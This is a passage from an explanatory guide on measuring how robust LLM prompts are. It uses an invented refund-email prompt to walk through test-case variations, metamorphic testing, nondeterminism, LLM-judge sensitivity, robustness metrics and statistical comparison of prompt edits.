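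These calculations assume that each run is an independent draw. Some failures are more consistent than that, like the seven cases in *Confidently Wrong* that failed in every run. If an email failed in all 20 runs before an edit, one correct reply afterward is fairly good evidence that the edit changed something.

It is harder to tell whether an edit has fixed a rare failure. If a prompt fails on an email in one run out of 20, a single retry will succeed 95% of the time even if nobody has changed the prompt. As models improve and failures become rarer, one good reply becomes weaker evidence that an edit has worked. Rerunning the two-order email, however many times, also can't show whether the edit has broken the replies to emails about a single order.

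## Building a set of test variations

Testing how a prompt handles different emails takes a set of test cases, because rerunning one email only tests that email. The order of the steps matters: writing down what the prompt must do, collecting real inputs, making variations of them, confirming that the right answers are still known, and keeping some cases back.

### Writing rules that a reply can break

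A rule is useful for testing if someone can look at a reply and decide whether it breaks the rule. "Keep a polite tone" is hard to judge, while "reply with a number and nothing else" is easy. For the invented refund prompt, the shop might write:

- The reply is one number, with no other text.
- The number is the total that the customer paid for the items they are returning.
- If the items come from several orders, the number is the sum for all of them.
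- Shipping counts only for items that arrived damaged.

The third rule isn't in the template, and the shop can write it only because it knows what it wants. A list copied from the prompt would have the same gaps as the prompt, so the rules should come from what the prompt's owner needs.

Software can write a first draft of the test set. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux et al., 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to list the inputs a prompt expects and the rules its output must follow. One example prompt asks for a word's part of speech and includes the instruction "Return only the part of speech tag." The tool turns this instruction into a rule against extra text and writes test inputs for it. It also reverses each rule and writes inputs that might lead a model to break the original. For example, it picks the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb, to try to get a model to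 give several tags.

The researchers tried the tool on 22 prompts and four open-weight models. On every model, its inputs led to more rule-breaking replies than inputs GPT-5 wrote from one detailed instruction, and the reversed rules worked better than the plain ones. Each test ran once and an LLM judge marked the replies, so some failures will be due to chance or judging mistakes, but these should affect both sets of tests about equally.

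On average, 89% of the extracted rules were in the prompts. The rest can be useful because they show where the model filled a gap. For a prompt that sorts news articles, the invented rules pointed to questions the writer had left open, such as what to do with an article that fits two categories.

Sharma and colleagues also report 96.8% agreement between the original prompts and versions rebuilt from the extracted rules. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the figure is a cosine similarity between failure rates, which depends only on their proportions. If the original prompt failed 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% of the tests on four models, and the rebuilt one failed 20%, 20%, 40% and 50%, the similarity would still be 97%.

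A more serious limitation is that PromptPex checks whether a reply obeys the prompt, not whether it is correct. Its judge is not given the input, so in the refund example it would accept 40 as a reply to the email about two orders, because 40 is a number. Someone still has to supply the right amount or find a way to test without it.

### Collecting inputs and sorting them by feature

The next step is to collect inputs from actual use, with personal details replaced. A random sample can miss rare cases. If one email in 50 is about two orders, a sample of 50 emails has a 36% chance of containing no such email. So it is safer to list the features that could matter, such as the number of orders or how the customer writes the amount, and then look for emails with each one.

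This way of working goes back to CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. The tester fills in a grid. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer the same.
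- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint about an airline should not make its sentiment more positive.

Testing one feature at a time can expose failures that overall accuracy hides. After training on film reviews, the 2018 model BERT was right on 91.5% of ordinary reviews containing a negation but failed on 84.8% of simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Current models are far better, but an average can still hide a weak spot.

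The researchers also asked 18 people to test a model for two hours. Six had no special help, six had a list of abilities to consider, and six had both the list and a tool for filling templates with different words. The table gives the average per person.

| | No help | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
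| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the list. The templates gave each test about 40 times as many cases, but people using them found, on average, less than one additional bug, a difference that could easily be due to chance with such small groups. Deciding what to test seems to matter more than producing many cases.

The list can also help people who already test carefully. A Microsoft team spent about five hours applying CheckList to their own commercial model, which had been through many rounds of testing and customer complaints. They came up with roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs they had not known about.

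### Testing without labeled answers

For a prompt in daily use, input changes should usually come first, because every email is different. Wording changes matter more when the owner is about to edit the template or suspects that it works only because of lucky phrasing. A single test should not change both, because a failure would then have two possible causes.

Working out the correct answer to every new test case by hand is slow. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed for ordinary software in 1998, avoids most of this work. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates the idea with squaring. Even without knowing the square of 1,739, we know that −1,739 must have the same square. If a program gives two different results, at least one is wrong.

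A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication, which for two inputs is

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ is the original input, x₂ is the altered one, and f(x) is the system's output for input x. If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. The tester alters an input so that Rᵢ holds, runs the system on both versions, and records a violation if Rₒ does not hold.

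Three relations for the invented refund prompt show the main types:

| Type | Change to the email | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unchanged | Add a sentence about how annoyed the customer is | The reply stays the same |
| Answer changed in a known way | Join an email returning a kettle to one returning a lamp | The new reply is the sum of the two separate replies |
| Order irrelevant | Mention the lamp before the kettle | The reply stays the same |

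Nobody has to look up a price for any of these tests, so the shop can write a relation once and apply it to thousands of emails.

A relation can be too weak to catch many errors. "Returning another item never lowers the refund" is true, but a prompt that always replied 40 would pass. A relation can also be too strong. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example that changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change a label of positive, neutral or negative. That is reasonable for three labels, but if the system scores how positive the text is, the score should probably rise.

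### What LLMORPH found

To test the method, Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks, and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMORPH. They then ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all of which are now old. The inputs came from four benchmarks, which covered answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. They varied only the inputs and kept the instructions fixed.

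On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. The rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation, and from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2.

Some violations are false alarms. The researchers read more than 900 violations and judged 62% to be real faults. If that share held for all violations, about 11% of all the tests exposed a real fault. *LLMORPH*, a shorter description of the tool (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

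Most false alarms came from changes that altered the input too much or too little. One supposedly harmless misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Others occurred because the tool compared free-text outputs with a similarity score, which sometimes treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different answers. The refund prompt avoids this problem because its outputs are numbers, which a program can compare exactly.

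Even a real inconsistency may not show which answer is wrong. In one example, GPT-4o was given a short passage stating that the area where a glacier forms is a cirque, and was asked which features glaciers form. It replied "unknown" at first and "cirque" after the tool added some spaces. Cho and colleagues count "unknown" as correct because, they argue, cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. But glaciers do carve cirques, so the second reply is true even though the passage doesn't support it.

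The benchmarks came with correct answers, so the researchers could also see what metamorphic testing misses:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

When the original answer was wrong, the relation still held nearly three-quarters of the time, usually because the model made a similar mistake on both versions. The refund prompt could fail in the same way. If the model used the list price instead of the price paid, the refund for a kettle and a lamp together would still equal the sum of their separate refunds. But in 11% of the tests, the original answer was right and the relation failed, so checking only the original answers would have missed the problem.

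A test can also fail by chance. The researchers reran about 99,000 failed tests until each had run ten times. Only 28% failed every time, and nearly 40% failed in half the runs or fewer. The researchers conclude that inconsistency between runs is not a major concern. That may be true for a study of half a million tests, but a developer looking at one failed test should rerun it before editing anything.

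A sensible compromise is to work out the answers to a few dozen inputs by hand, then use relations to extend the set. Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their own system.

### Who should write the variations

People write better variations than software does, but they write few of them. Templates work well for multiplying simple cases. Ribeiro and colleagues combined lists of negations, verbs and nouns to produce every sentence of the form "I didn't love the food". For longer texts such as emails, testers usually have a language model reword real examples.

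Model-written paraphrases may be easier for models to handle than what people write. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases did little harm to most models' performance, and suggest that the rewriting may standardise the language or that models may handle model-written text better. Customers write half-sentences, leave out commas and forward old messages, and a model asked to reword an email will probably tidy up the text. Passing only on tidy paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a prompt will work on real emails.

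Paraphrases can be difficult for models. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing school science questions lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points for two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Models can also leave out cases that matter. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model paraphrased 53,966 questions and refused 31, typically because of explicit language. That is a tiny share of exam questions, but angry customers swear, and an online shop would want their emails in its test set. It is best to take the phrasing from real emails and use a model, preferably not the one under test, mainly to produce more in the same style.

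### Realistic noise or the worst case

Random noise can damage a prompt in ways that real typing errors rarely do. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested one model, LLaDA, on school maths problems. The model solved 76.5% of them when they contained misspellings that people had made and the numerals were intact, but 37% when software swapped neighbouring characters instead. Much of that difference is probably not brittleness, because swapping the digits in "$40" gives a different problem.

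Some tools produce more realistic typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduces one that imitates the slips people make on the keyboard layout of their own language, and people checked that the results looked natural. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) uses a dictionary of real misspellings. It also classes as human-like a method that places typos unrealistically, targeting the most important words to make the model fail, though the individual errors may be realistic.

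Worst-case tests are nevertheless a good way to find faults quickly. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, first estimated which words most influenced a model's answer. One method hides a word and measures how much the model's score changes:

influence of a word = f(x) − f(x without the word)

A language model then weakened or removed the most influential word, or added a distracting one. This produced 2.3 times as many verified failures as changes chosen by simple rules of thumb. The experiments covered only small models trained for a single task, with at most about half a billion parameters, so the advantage may differ for a prompt on a large general model.

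A test set for estimating how often a prompt will fail in use needs realistic noise in realistic amounts. Worst cases are also worth testing to find weaknesses to repair. They belong in a separate file, because a single accuracy score for both groups would neither estimate the failure rate in use nor show how well the prompt handles the worst cases.

### Checking that the right answer is still known

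Romanou and colleagues' procedure is a good model for checking variations. Three experts compared 35 pairs of original and altered questions for each combination of a benchmark and one of the four riskiest changes. They first decided whether the change had damaged something essential. If it had, they recorded whether that was a logical word, a mathematical expression or a scientific term. GPT-5 then followed the same steps on 100 pairs per combination.

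The five failures GPT-5 found were in predictable places. For example, splitting the words in "greater than" can change a question's logic, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a relation between quantities ambiguous. The researchers had already kept typos out of equations.

Such a low count is probably too optimistic. If GPT-5 also flagged almost none of the pairs that the experts reviewed, the experts must have objected to about one pair in twenty, since GPT-5 disagreed with them on 6%. An LLM judge may be too lenient here, because a strong model can read badly damaged text.

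Three people scored each paraphrase from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the scores were 4 or 5. When nearly every paraphrase is good, it is hard to tell whether the readers are judging carefully or giving high scores out of habit. The researchers therefore mixed in deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to see whether the readers would give them lower scores. A small team can easily do the same.

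Automatic checks can remove obvious failures before anyone reads the variations. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a program compares the numbers in a paraphrased maths problem with those in the original and triggers a new paraphrase if they differ. *RoParQ* (2025) instead gives the paraphrasing model the answer along with the question, to help it write a version that still has the same answer. This is sensible, but someone should check that the new wording doesn't hint at the answer.

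Chen and Besenk use a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, and apply it in both directions:

score = min(P(x′ follows from x), P(x follows from x′))

Here x is the original and x′ is the variation. If the variation adds a claim, it no longer follows from the original, and if it drops a claim, the original no longer follows from it. Taking the lower of the two entailment probabilities catches both kinds of change.

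The score is not reliable enough to replace a reader. In one of Chen and Besenk's examples, a review that praises a film's "fresh perspective" is changed to call the perspective "fresh, albeit terrible". The score is 0.65, although most people would say the opinion had changed. Chen and Besenk also reject variations that read much less naturally than the original. You would have to turn this filter off to test the effect of typing errors.

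As a final check, a person should work out the answer from the variation alone, without seeing the stored answer. If the two answers differ, the variation should be fixed or discarded.

### Variations of a refund email

Suppose that a customer of the invented shop writes, "I'd like to return the kettle I bought for $40." The correct reply is 40. The shop could start with these variations:

| Variation | Change | Correct reply | Should the reply stay the same? |
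|---|---|---|---|
| Second order | Adds a $25 lamp from another order | 65 | No, it rises by 25 |
| Currency symbol | "USD 40" instead of "$40" | 40 | Yes |
| Amount in words | "forty dollars" | 40 | Yes |
| Quoted earlier email | Adds the shop's confirmation, with a list price of $55 and $40 paid | 40 | Yes |
| Typing errors | "retrun the kettel" | 40 | Yes |

Each of these variations has a similar version that would be a bad test. Changing "$40" to "£40" changes the currency. A typo that turns "$40" into "$400" changes the claim. If the quoted email were an old request to return a toaster, even a human reader might not know whether the customer still wanted to return it.

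The automatic comparison of numbers works for the currency symbol, typing errors and ordinary rewording. It would wrongly reject three other good variations, because the second order adds a 25, "forty" contains no digits and the quoted confirmation adds a 55, so a person has to check those.

The features can also occur together. With three ways to write the amount, one or two orders, and a quoted email and typos each present or absent, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of the email. The shop doesn't need all of them at first. It can apply the four harmless changes one at a time to the single-order email and again to the two-order email, which makes ten emails including the two unaltered ones. Each altered email differs from its unaltered version in only one feature, so if it fails more often, the shop knows which feature to examine.

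### Holding some cases back

Editing a prompt until it passes a set of tests may produce one that works on little else. To detect this, the shop should set aside perhaps a quarter of its cases before it starts editing, and run them only when it thinks the prompt is ready.

All variations of an original email should go in the same set, either working or held-back. If the kettle email with typing errors is in the working set, the same email with "forty dollars" is hardly a new case in the held-back set. Długosz and colleagues similarly objected to counting fifty versions of one maths problem as fifty separate questions.

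It also helps to hold back one whole kind of variation, such as quoted emails. A fix that works on a kind of variation nobody considered while writing it is more likely to work on the next unfamiliar email. Once someone has edited the prompt to fix a held-back failure, that case belongs in the working set, and a new email should replace it.

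## Measuring how robust a prompt is

Chance and grading errors can both look like brittleness, so it is best to measure them before running the prompt once on each test case and counting the right answers.

### Running the same prompt again

Replies can vary even at temperature 0, partly because of rounding. A computer rounds the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the last digits of the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Rounding doesn't explain why the order would differ between two runs of the same prompt.

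A team at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, concluded in September 2025 that the main cause is the changing load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the software splits up its sums, which can slightly change the results. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the same request may land in a different batch each time. These small differences matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. The model may then choose the other token, and the rest of the reply follows from it.

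*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which batch size changed Qwen3-8B's reply to a prompt. The reply was the same when the prompt ran alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128. In a batch of 8 copies, the reply differed from the 58th token on. The example covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The effect on accuracy can be large for models that write out long reasoning, probably because a long reply offers more chances for a near-tie. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a 30-problem competition maths test had a standard deviation of up to 9 points, or about three problems. The variation almost vanished when the model computed with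 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, but customers of a commercial model usually can't choose the precision. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that evaluations, LLM judges and regression tests commonly rely on temperature 0 being reproducible.

The first thing to measure is how much the results vary when the prompt stays the same. Running every case five times will roughly sort the cases into those that always pass, sometimes pass, and never pass. The sorting is rough because a case with a 90% chance of success will still pass all five runs 59% of the time.

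Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these groups. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use a measure that does, called Passᵏ, the probability that k runs of the same case all succeed:

Passᵏ = average of θᵏ over all cases

where θ is a case's chance of success on one run. Imagine two prompts that are each right 80% of the time. With the first, every email has an 80% chance. With the second, four emails in five always work and the fifth always fails. Pass³ is 51% for the first prompt and 80% for the second. The second prompt is also easier to repair, since somebody can look at what the failing emails have in common.

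The simple way to estimate Passᵏ is to raise the observed success rate to the power k. If an email succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, this gives 0.8³, or 51%, for k = 3. But this overestimates on average, because lucky results raise the cube more than unlucky ones lower it. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of three runs that contain only successes, which is (8 × 7 × 6)/(10 × 9 × 8), or 47%. This method needs at least k runs. When k is larger than the number of runs, Tironi and colleagues fit a curve to the success rates of all the cases together and calculate Passᵏ from the curve. With 10 runs per case and k = 60, their method had an average error of 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 for the simple method. They still recommend the unbiased estimate when there are enough runs.

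### Checking the grader

The grader's mistakes also affect the score. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of right answers and wrongly passes 5% of wrong ones, a prompt with a true accuracy of 95% will score 90.5%. This affects every phrasing equally, but mistakes that depend on the phrasing are worse because they make scores differ between phrasings even when accuracy doesn't, as Hua and colleagues found with rigid answer matching.

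The invented shop can grade its refund prompt with a short program, but the program must accept exactly what the payment software accepts. If the payment software can read "65.00" and the grader accepts only "65", the test will count failures that no customer would notice. Reading about fifty graded replies will usually expose this kind of mismatch.

LLM judges need a more elaborate check, because their verdicts can depend on the wording of their own instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw each item four times, twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. For example, one wording asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other asked "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers then calculated

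effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement with itself

Subtracting the judge's self-agreement is meant to remove noise that would be there anyway. The table shows the average effect in percentage points, excluding judges whose self-agreement on a task was below 90%.

| What the judge decides | Possible answers | Judges | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 19 | −18.1 |
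| Whether a statement is accurate | yes or no | 24 | −5.7 |
| Which of two replies is better | A or B | 20 | −4.5 |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | A or B | 24 | −3.4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, gave a summary the same coherence score 99.8% of the time when the prompt's wording stayed the same and 79.2% of the time when it changed. Most of the score changes were a single point. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average effect of rewording shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 percentage points. A judge should therefore have only as many grades as the decision requires. Reducing the number of grades doesn't make the judge more certain, however, and one that varies between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale may be just as uncertain when it consistently answers "yes".

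A noisy judge can look stable in this test. For one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, verdicts on coherence matched 63.0% of the time when the same wording was repeated and 62.8% of the time when the wording changed. The measured effect of rewording is almost zero, but the verdict changes on more than a third of the summaries either way. The formula also tends to understate the effect for noisy judges. If rewording moves the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 70%, verdicts from the same wording match 54% of the time on average and verdicts from different wordings match 50% of the time, so a 20-point shift shows up as a loss of only 4 points. This is why Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results for a judge whose verdicts match less than 90% of the time when the same wording is repeated.

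How software calls the judge also matters. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. It is therefore worth testing a judge in the software that will use it.

The main weakness of *JudgeSense* is that nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions call for the same judgement. The researchers withdrew an earlier version partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so a judge that answered both instructions in a pair correctly seemed to contradict itself. The test also doesn't measure whether the judge is right, so a judge that always gives the same wrong verdict gets a perfect score.

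Even modest instability can matter when the things being compared are similar. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini judge four models with similar abilities, using 100 different wordings of the judging instructions. The ranking of the four models changed in 36% of the wordings.

### Accuracy, spread and the worst case

Suppose the shop has four phrasings of its refund template, A to D, and runs each once on four emails. In this table, 1 is a right answer and 0 is a wrong one.

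| Email | A | B | C | D | Email's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle for $40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Amount in words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Two orders | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Quoted earlier email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Phrasing's accuracy | 75% | 50% | 25% | 75% | |

Mean accuracy is the share of ones in the whole table, which is 9 out of 16, or 56%. It is a fair estimate of how a randomly chosen phrasing of this sort would do. But the shop will use only one phrasing, and no phrasing here scores 56%.

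The spread is 75 − 25 = 50 points. Spread is easy to explain, but it depends heavily on how many phrasings the tester tries. If ten phrasings each have a 90% chance of success on every email, the best will beat the worst by about 9 points on average over 100 emails, purely by luck. The best phrasing will score between 94% and 95% on average, although its true accuracy is 90%. So anyone who picks the best of several phrasings should measure it again on new cases before trusting its score.

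Averaging over many kinds of cases can also hide the spread between prompts. Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 100 templates on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. When scores were averaged over all subjects, the spreads were fairly small, but within a single subject, most models had an average spread of around 10 points.

Worst-case accuracy can mean the accuracy of the worst phrasing or the share of emails that every phrasing gets right. Both are 25% here, since phrasing C scores 25% and only the plain kettle email passes with all four phrasings. The two numbers are often far apart. If ten phrasings are each right on 95% of emails and no two fail on the same email, the worst phrasing scores 95%, but only 50% of emails pass with all ten. The first number is useful to someone who has to use one phrasing, and the second to someone who wants to know which emails pass whatever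 the wording. Like the spread, both depend on how many phrasings the tester tries.

### Following each case across phrasings

Two phrasings with the same accuracy can fail on different emails, so it helps to compare their results case by case. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with PromptSensiScore, which finds the average difference in marks between every pair of phrasings for each case, then averages over the cases.

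The four phrasings in the table make six pairs. All four agree on the first and last emails, so these score 0. On the email with the amount in words, phrasing C differs from the other three, so three of the six pairs disagree and the score is 0.5. On the two-order email, four pairs disagree, which gives 0.67. The average over the four emails is 0.29, so two phrasings picked at random will give different marks 29% of the time. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a score below 0.1 as robust, but they add that some tasks need a lower score. For payments, even a score of 0.1 would be alarming, because it means one disagreement in ten.

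PromptSensiScore needs marks, and therefore usually known answers. Errica and colleagues propose a measure for classification tasks that doesn't. They ask a model to reword the prompt, run about 30 versions on each input, and count how often each class comes up. The sensitivity of one input is

S = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) / ln C

where p(c) is the share of versions that chose class c, and C is the number of classes. If all the versions choose the same class, S is 0. If they spread evenly over every class, S is 1. With six classes, an even split between two of them gives ln 2 / ln 6, or 0.39.

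The most sensitive inputs are a good place to look for gaps in the prompt. In one test, Llama 3 sorted questions into six classes by type of answer. The ten most sensitive questions were all about dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" The expected class was "Number", but the prompt didn't say that dates counted as numbers. After the researchers added this rule, accuracy on these ten questions across the 30 rewordings rose from 51% to 86%. The improvement may be smaller on other date questions, because the researchers got the idea for the rule from these ten.

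A model can have low sensitivity and still give wrong answers. When Llama 3 sorted scientific abstracts by field, its average sensitivity was only about 0.03 to 0.04, but its micro-F1, a measure of correctness that runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.6.

Errica and colleagues also define consistency, which compares two inputs that belong in the same class:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

Here p(c) and q(c) are the shares of versions that put the first and second input in class c. Suppose every version labels one date question "Number", while 60% label another "Number" and 40% label it "Description". The consistency is then 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. The researchers suggest reading consistency together with sensitivity. If both are high, rewording causes the same mistakes throughout the class, so better wording might help all of its members. If sensitivity is high and consistency is low, the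 problem may be in the model rather than the prompt.

Consistency is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that always picks the same wrong class gets a perfect 1. The published formula also counts each input paired with itself, and those pairs always score 1. With five inputs in a class, they make up a fifth of the average, so a team with few test inputs should leave them out.

### Splitting the variance

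Some wrong answers come from hard emails and others from unlucky phrasings. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by dividing the variance of the marks:

total variance = variance between cases + average variance within a case

The first part is large if some cases are consistently harder than others, and the second is large if the same case passes with some phrasings and fails with others. The prompt share, which the researchers call the brittleness score, is the second part divided by the total.

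For marks of 0 and 1 with a mean of m, the variance is m(1 − m). The invented table has a mean of 0.5625, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The variances within the four emails are 0, 0.1875, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.109. That leaves 0.137 for the differences between emails. As a check, the email averages of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0 also have a variance of 0.137. The prompt share is 0.109/0.246, or 44%.

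When answers are marked right or wrong, PromptSensiScore is 2n/(n − 1) times the variance within cases, where n is the number of phrasings, so there is no need to report both. Here that is 8/3 × 0.109, which gives 0.29 again.

The 44% is too high if chance played a part, because one run per phrasing can't separate the effect of the phrasing from chance. Suppose every phrasing has the same 30% chance of getting a particular email right. Running each of the four once will still give a mixture of right and wrong answers 75% of the time, and the formula will attribute all of that variation to the phrasing. Romanou and colleagues also used single runs, so they describe their estimate as an upper bound.

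Repeated runs let the shop separate out a third part of the variance, due to chance. Suppose the shop runs the two-order email ten times with each phrasing, and A to D succeed 6, 5, 4 and 5 times. The average is still 50%, and the variance is still 0.25, but only 0.005 of it lies between the phrasings. The other 0.245 lies between runs of the same phrasing. Even 0.005 is no more than chance would produce, so the shop would have wasted its time looking for a phrasing that suits two-order emails. If the other three emails give the same results on every run, the prompt share falls from 44% to 20%.

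A prompt share also doesn't measure how many answers are wrong, so a report should always give the accuracy too. If 100 emails are each tested with four phrasings and only one of the 400 answers is wrong, the prompt share is 75%, because that one failure happened with one phrasing and not with the other three. A prompt that always fails on half of the emails and always works on the rest has a prompt share of 0%.

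The next table shows which of these measures need known answers and what each can miss.

| Measure | Needs known answers | Can look good even if |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | Yes | One phrasing fails badly |
| Spread | Yes | Each phrasing fails on different cases |
| Accuracy of the worst phrasing | Yes | An untested phrasing is much worse |
| Sensitivity | No | Every phrasing gives the same wrong answer |
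| Consistency | Yes, the classes | Every input gets the same wrong class |
| PromptSensiScore | Usually | Every phrasing fails on the same cases |
| Prompt share | Yes | Most cases always fail |

### Comparing two prompts

To find out whether an edit has helped, you can run the old and new prompts on the same cases and count the results that changed. If an edit to the refund template fixes 12 emails out of 100 and breaks 5, accuracy goes up by 7 points. The other 83 emails have the same result under both versions, so the only evidence for which is better is the 12 to 5 split among the 17 that changed.

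If the edit made no real difference, each of those 17 would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of 12 or more heads in 17 coin tosses is 9,402/131,072, or about 7%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.14. This calculation is called the exact McNemar test. An edit with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, so the 7-point gain is encouraging but not convincing.

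The same gain is much stronger evidence when the edit breaks fewer emails. If the edit had fixed 7 emails and broken none, the p-value would be 0.016. With 12 fixes, the p-value would be below 0.05 only if the edit broke at most 3 emails. The totals alone, say 80 right against 87, don't show how many emails the edit fixed and broke. A test that treats the two results as if they came from different sets of emails gives a p-value of roughly 0.2 whichever emails changed.

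It also helps to run the old prompt twice and compare the results. If the two runs differ on 15 emails, a difference of 17 between the old and new prompts could be mostly random variation. If the two runs match, almost all 17 changes must come from the edit, although the test still doesn't show whether the edit would help on other emails. When results for many emails vary between runs, it is better to run each email several times with both prompts and compare the success rates.

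The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the emails are independent, but five variations of one kettle email are not. The bootstrap, the resampling method that Długosz and colleagues used on the maths problems, can account for this. You redraw the original emails at random, allowing the same email to be drawn more than once and keeping each email's variations and runs together, then calculate the difference in accuracy between the two prompts. After a couple of thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives a reasonable range. Bellibatlu and colleagues used 2,000 draws and also kept each item's repeats and rewordings together.

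### How many cases are enough

If a prompt is right on 90 of 100 independent cases, its true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower. The simplest 95% range is

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.90 ± 0.059

or roughly 84% to 96%. A more careful formula, the Wilson interval, gives 83% to 94%, and it is the better choice when accuracy is close to 100%. To halve the width of the range takes four times as many cases.

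Running a prompt five times on the same 100 emails gives a better estimate of how it does on those emails, but you need new emails to learn how it does on others. The curve-fitting method of Tironi and colleagues has the same limit. On a maths test with 30 problems and five runs of each, its 95% ranges were 25 to 30 points wide.

Even a perfect score on 100 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, because a prompt with a true accuracy of 97% will pass all 100 about 5% of the time. To be equally sure that the prompt fails on fewer than one email in 1,000, the shop needs to test about 3,000 emails with no failures. Few teams can check that many by hand, which is a good reason to have a program that stops suspicious payments, whatever the test score.

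Small samples can also miss real brittleness. *JudgeSense* used 130 to 250 items per task. In 36 of the 87 judge-task combinations the researchers considered interpretable, the measured effect of rewording was smaller than the test could reliably detect. The researchers call these results uninformative, which is more accurate than "no effect".

### Getting an estimate from fewer runs

Testing 100 emails with ten phrasings and five runs takes 5,000 calls to the model. *DOVE*, a much larger research collection by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, combines 13 phrasings of the instructions with 6 ways of labeling the answer options, 7 separators, 6 orders of the options, and either zero or five few-shot examples. That makes 6,552 versions of each question. It has more than 250 million answers from small open-weight models, and would cost over $25,000 to produce on rented computers.

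One model's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% across versions of the prompt. Such extremes may be due more to the order of the options than to the wording. Some versions always put the correct option first, so a model that always picks the first option would score 100% on those and almost nothing on versions that never do.

The collection is still useful for finding out how to choose a prompt without testing every version fully. Habba and colleagues acted as if they had seen only a small sample of the answers and compared ways of picking a version without few-shot examples. Choosing the version with the highest score in the sample became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. It worked better to choose each element separately, such as the separator or the labels, by its average score across all the other variations.

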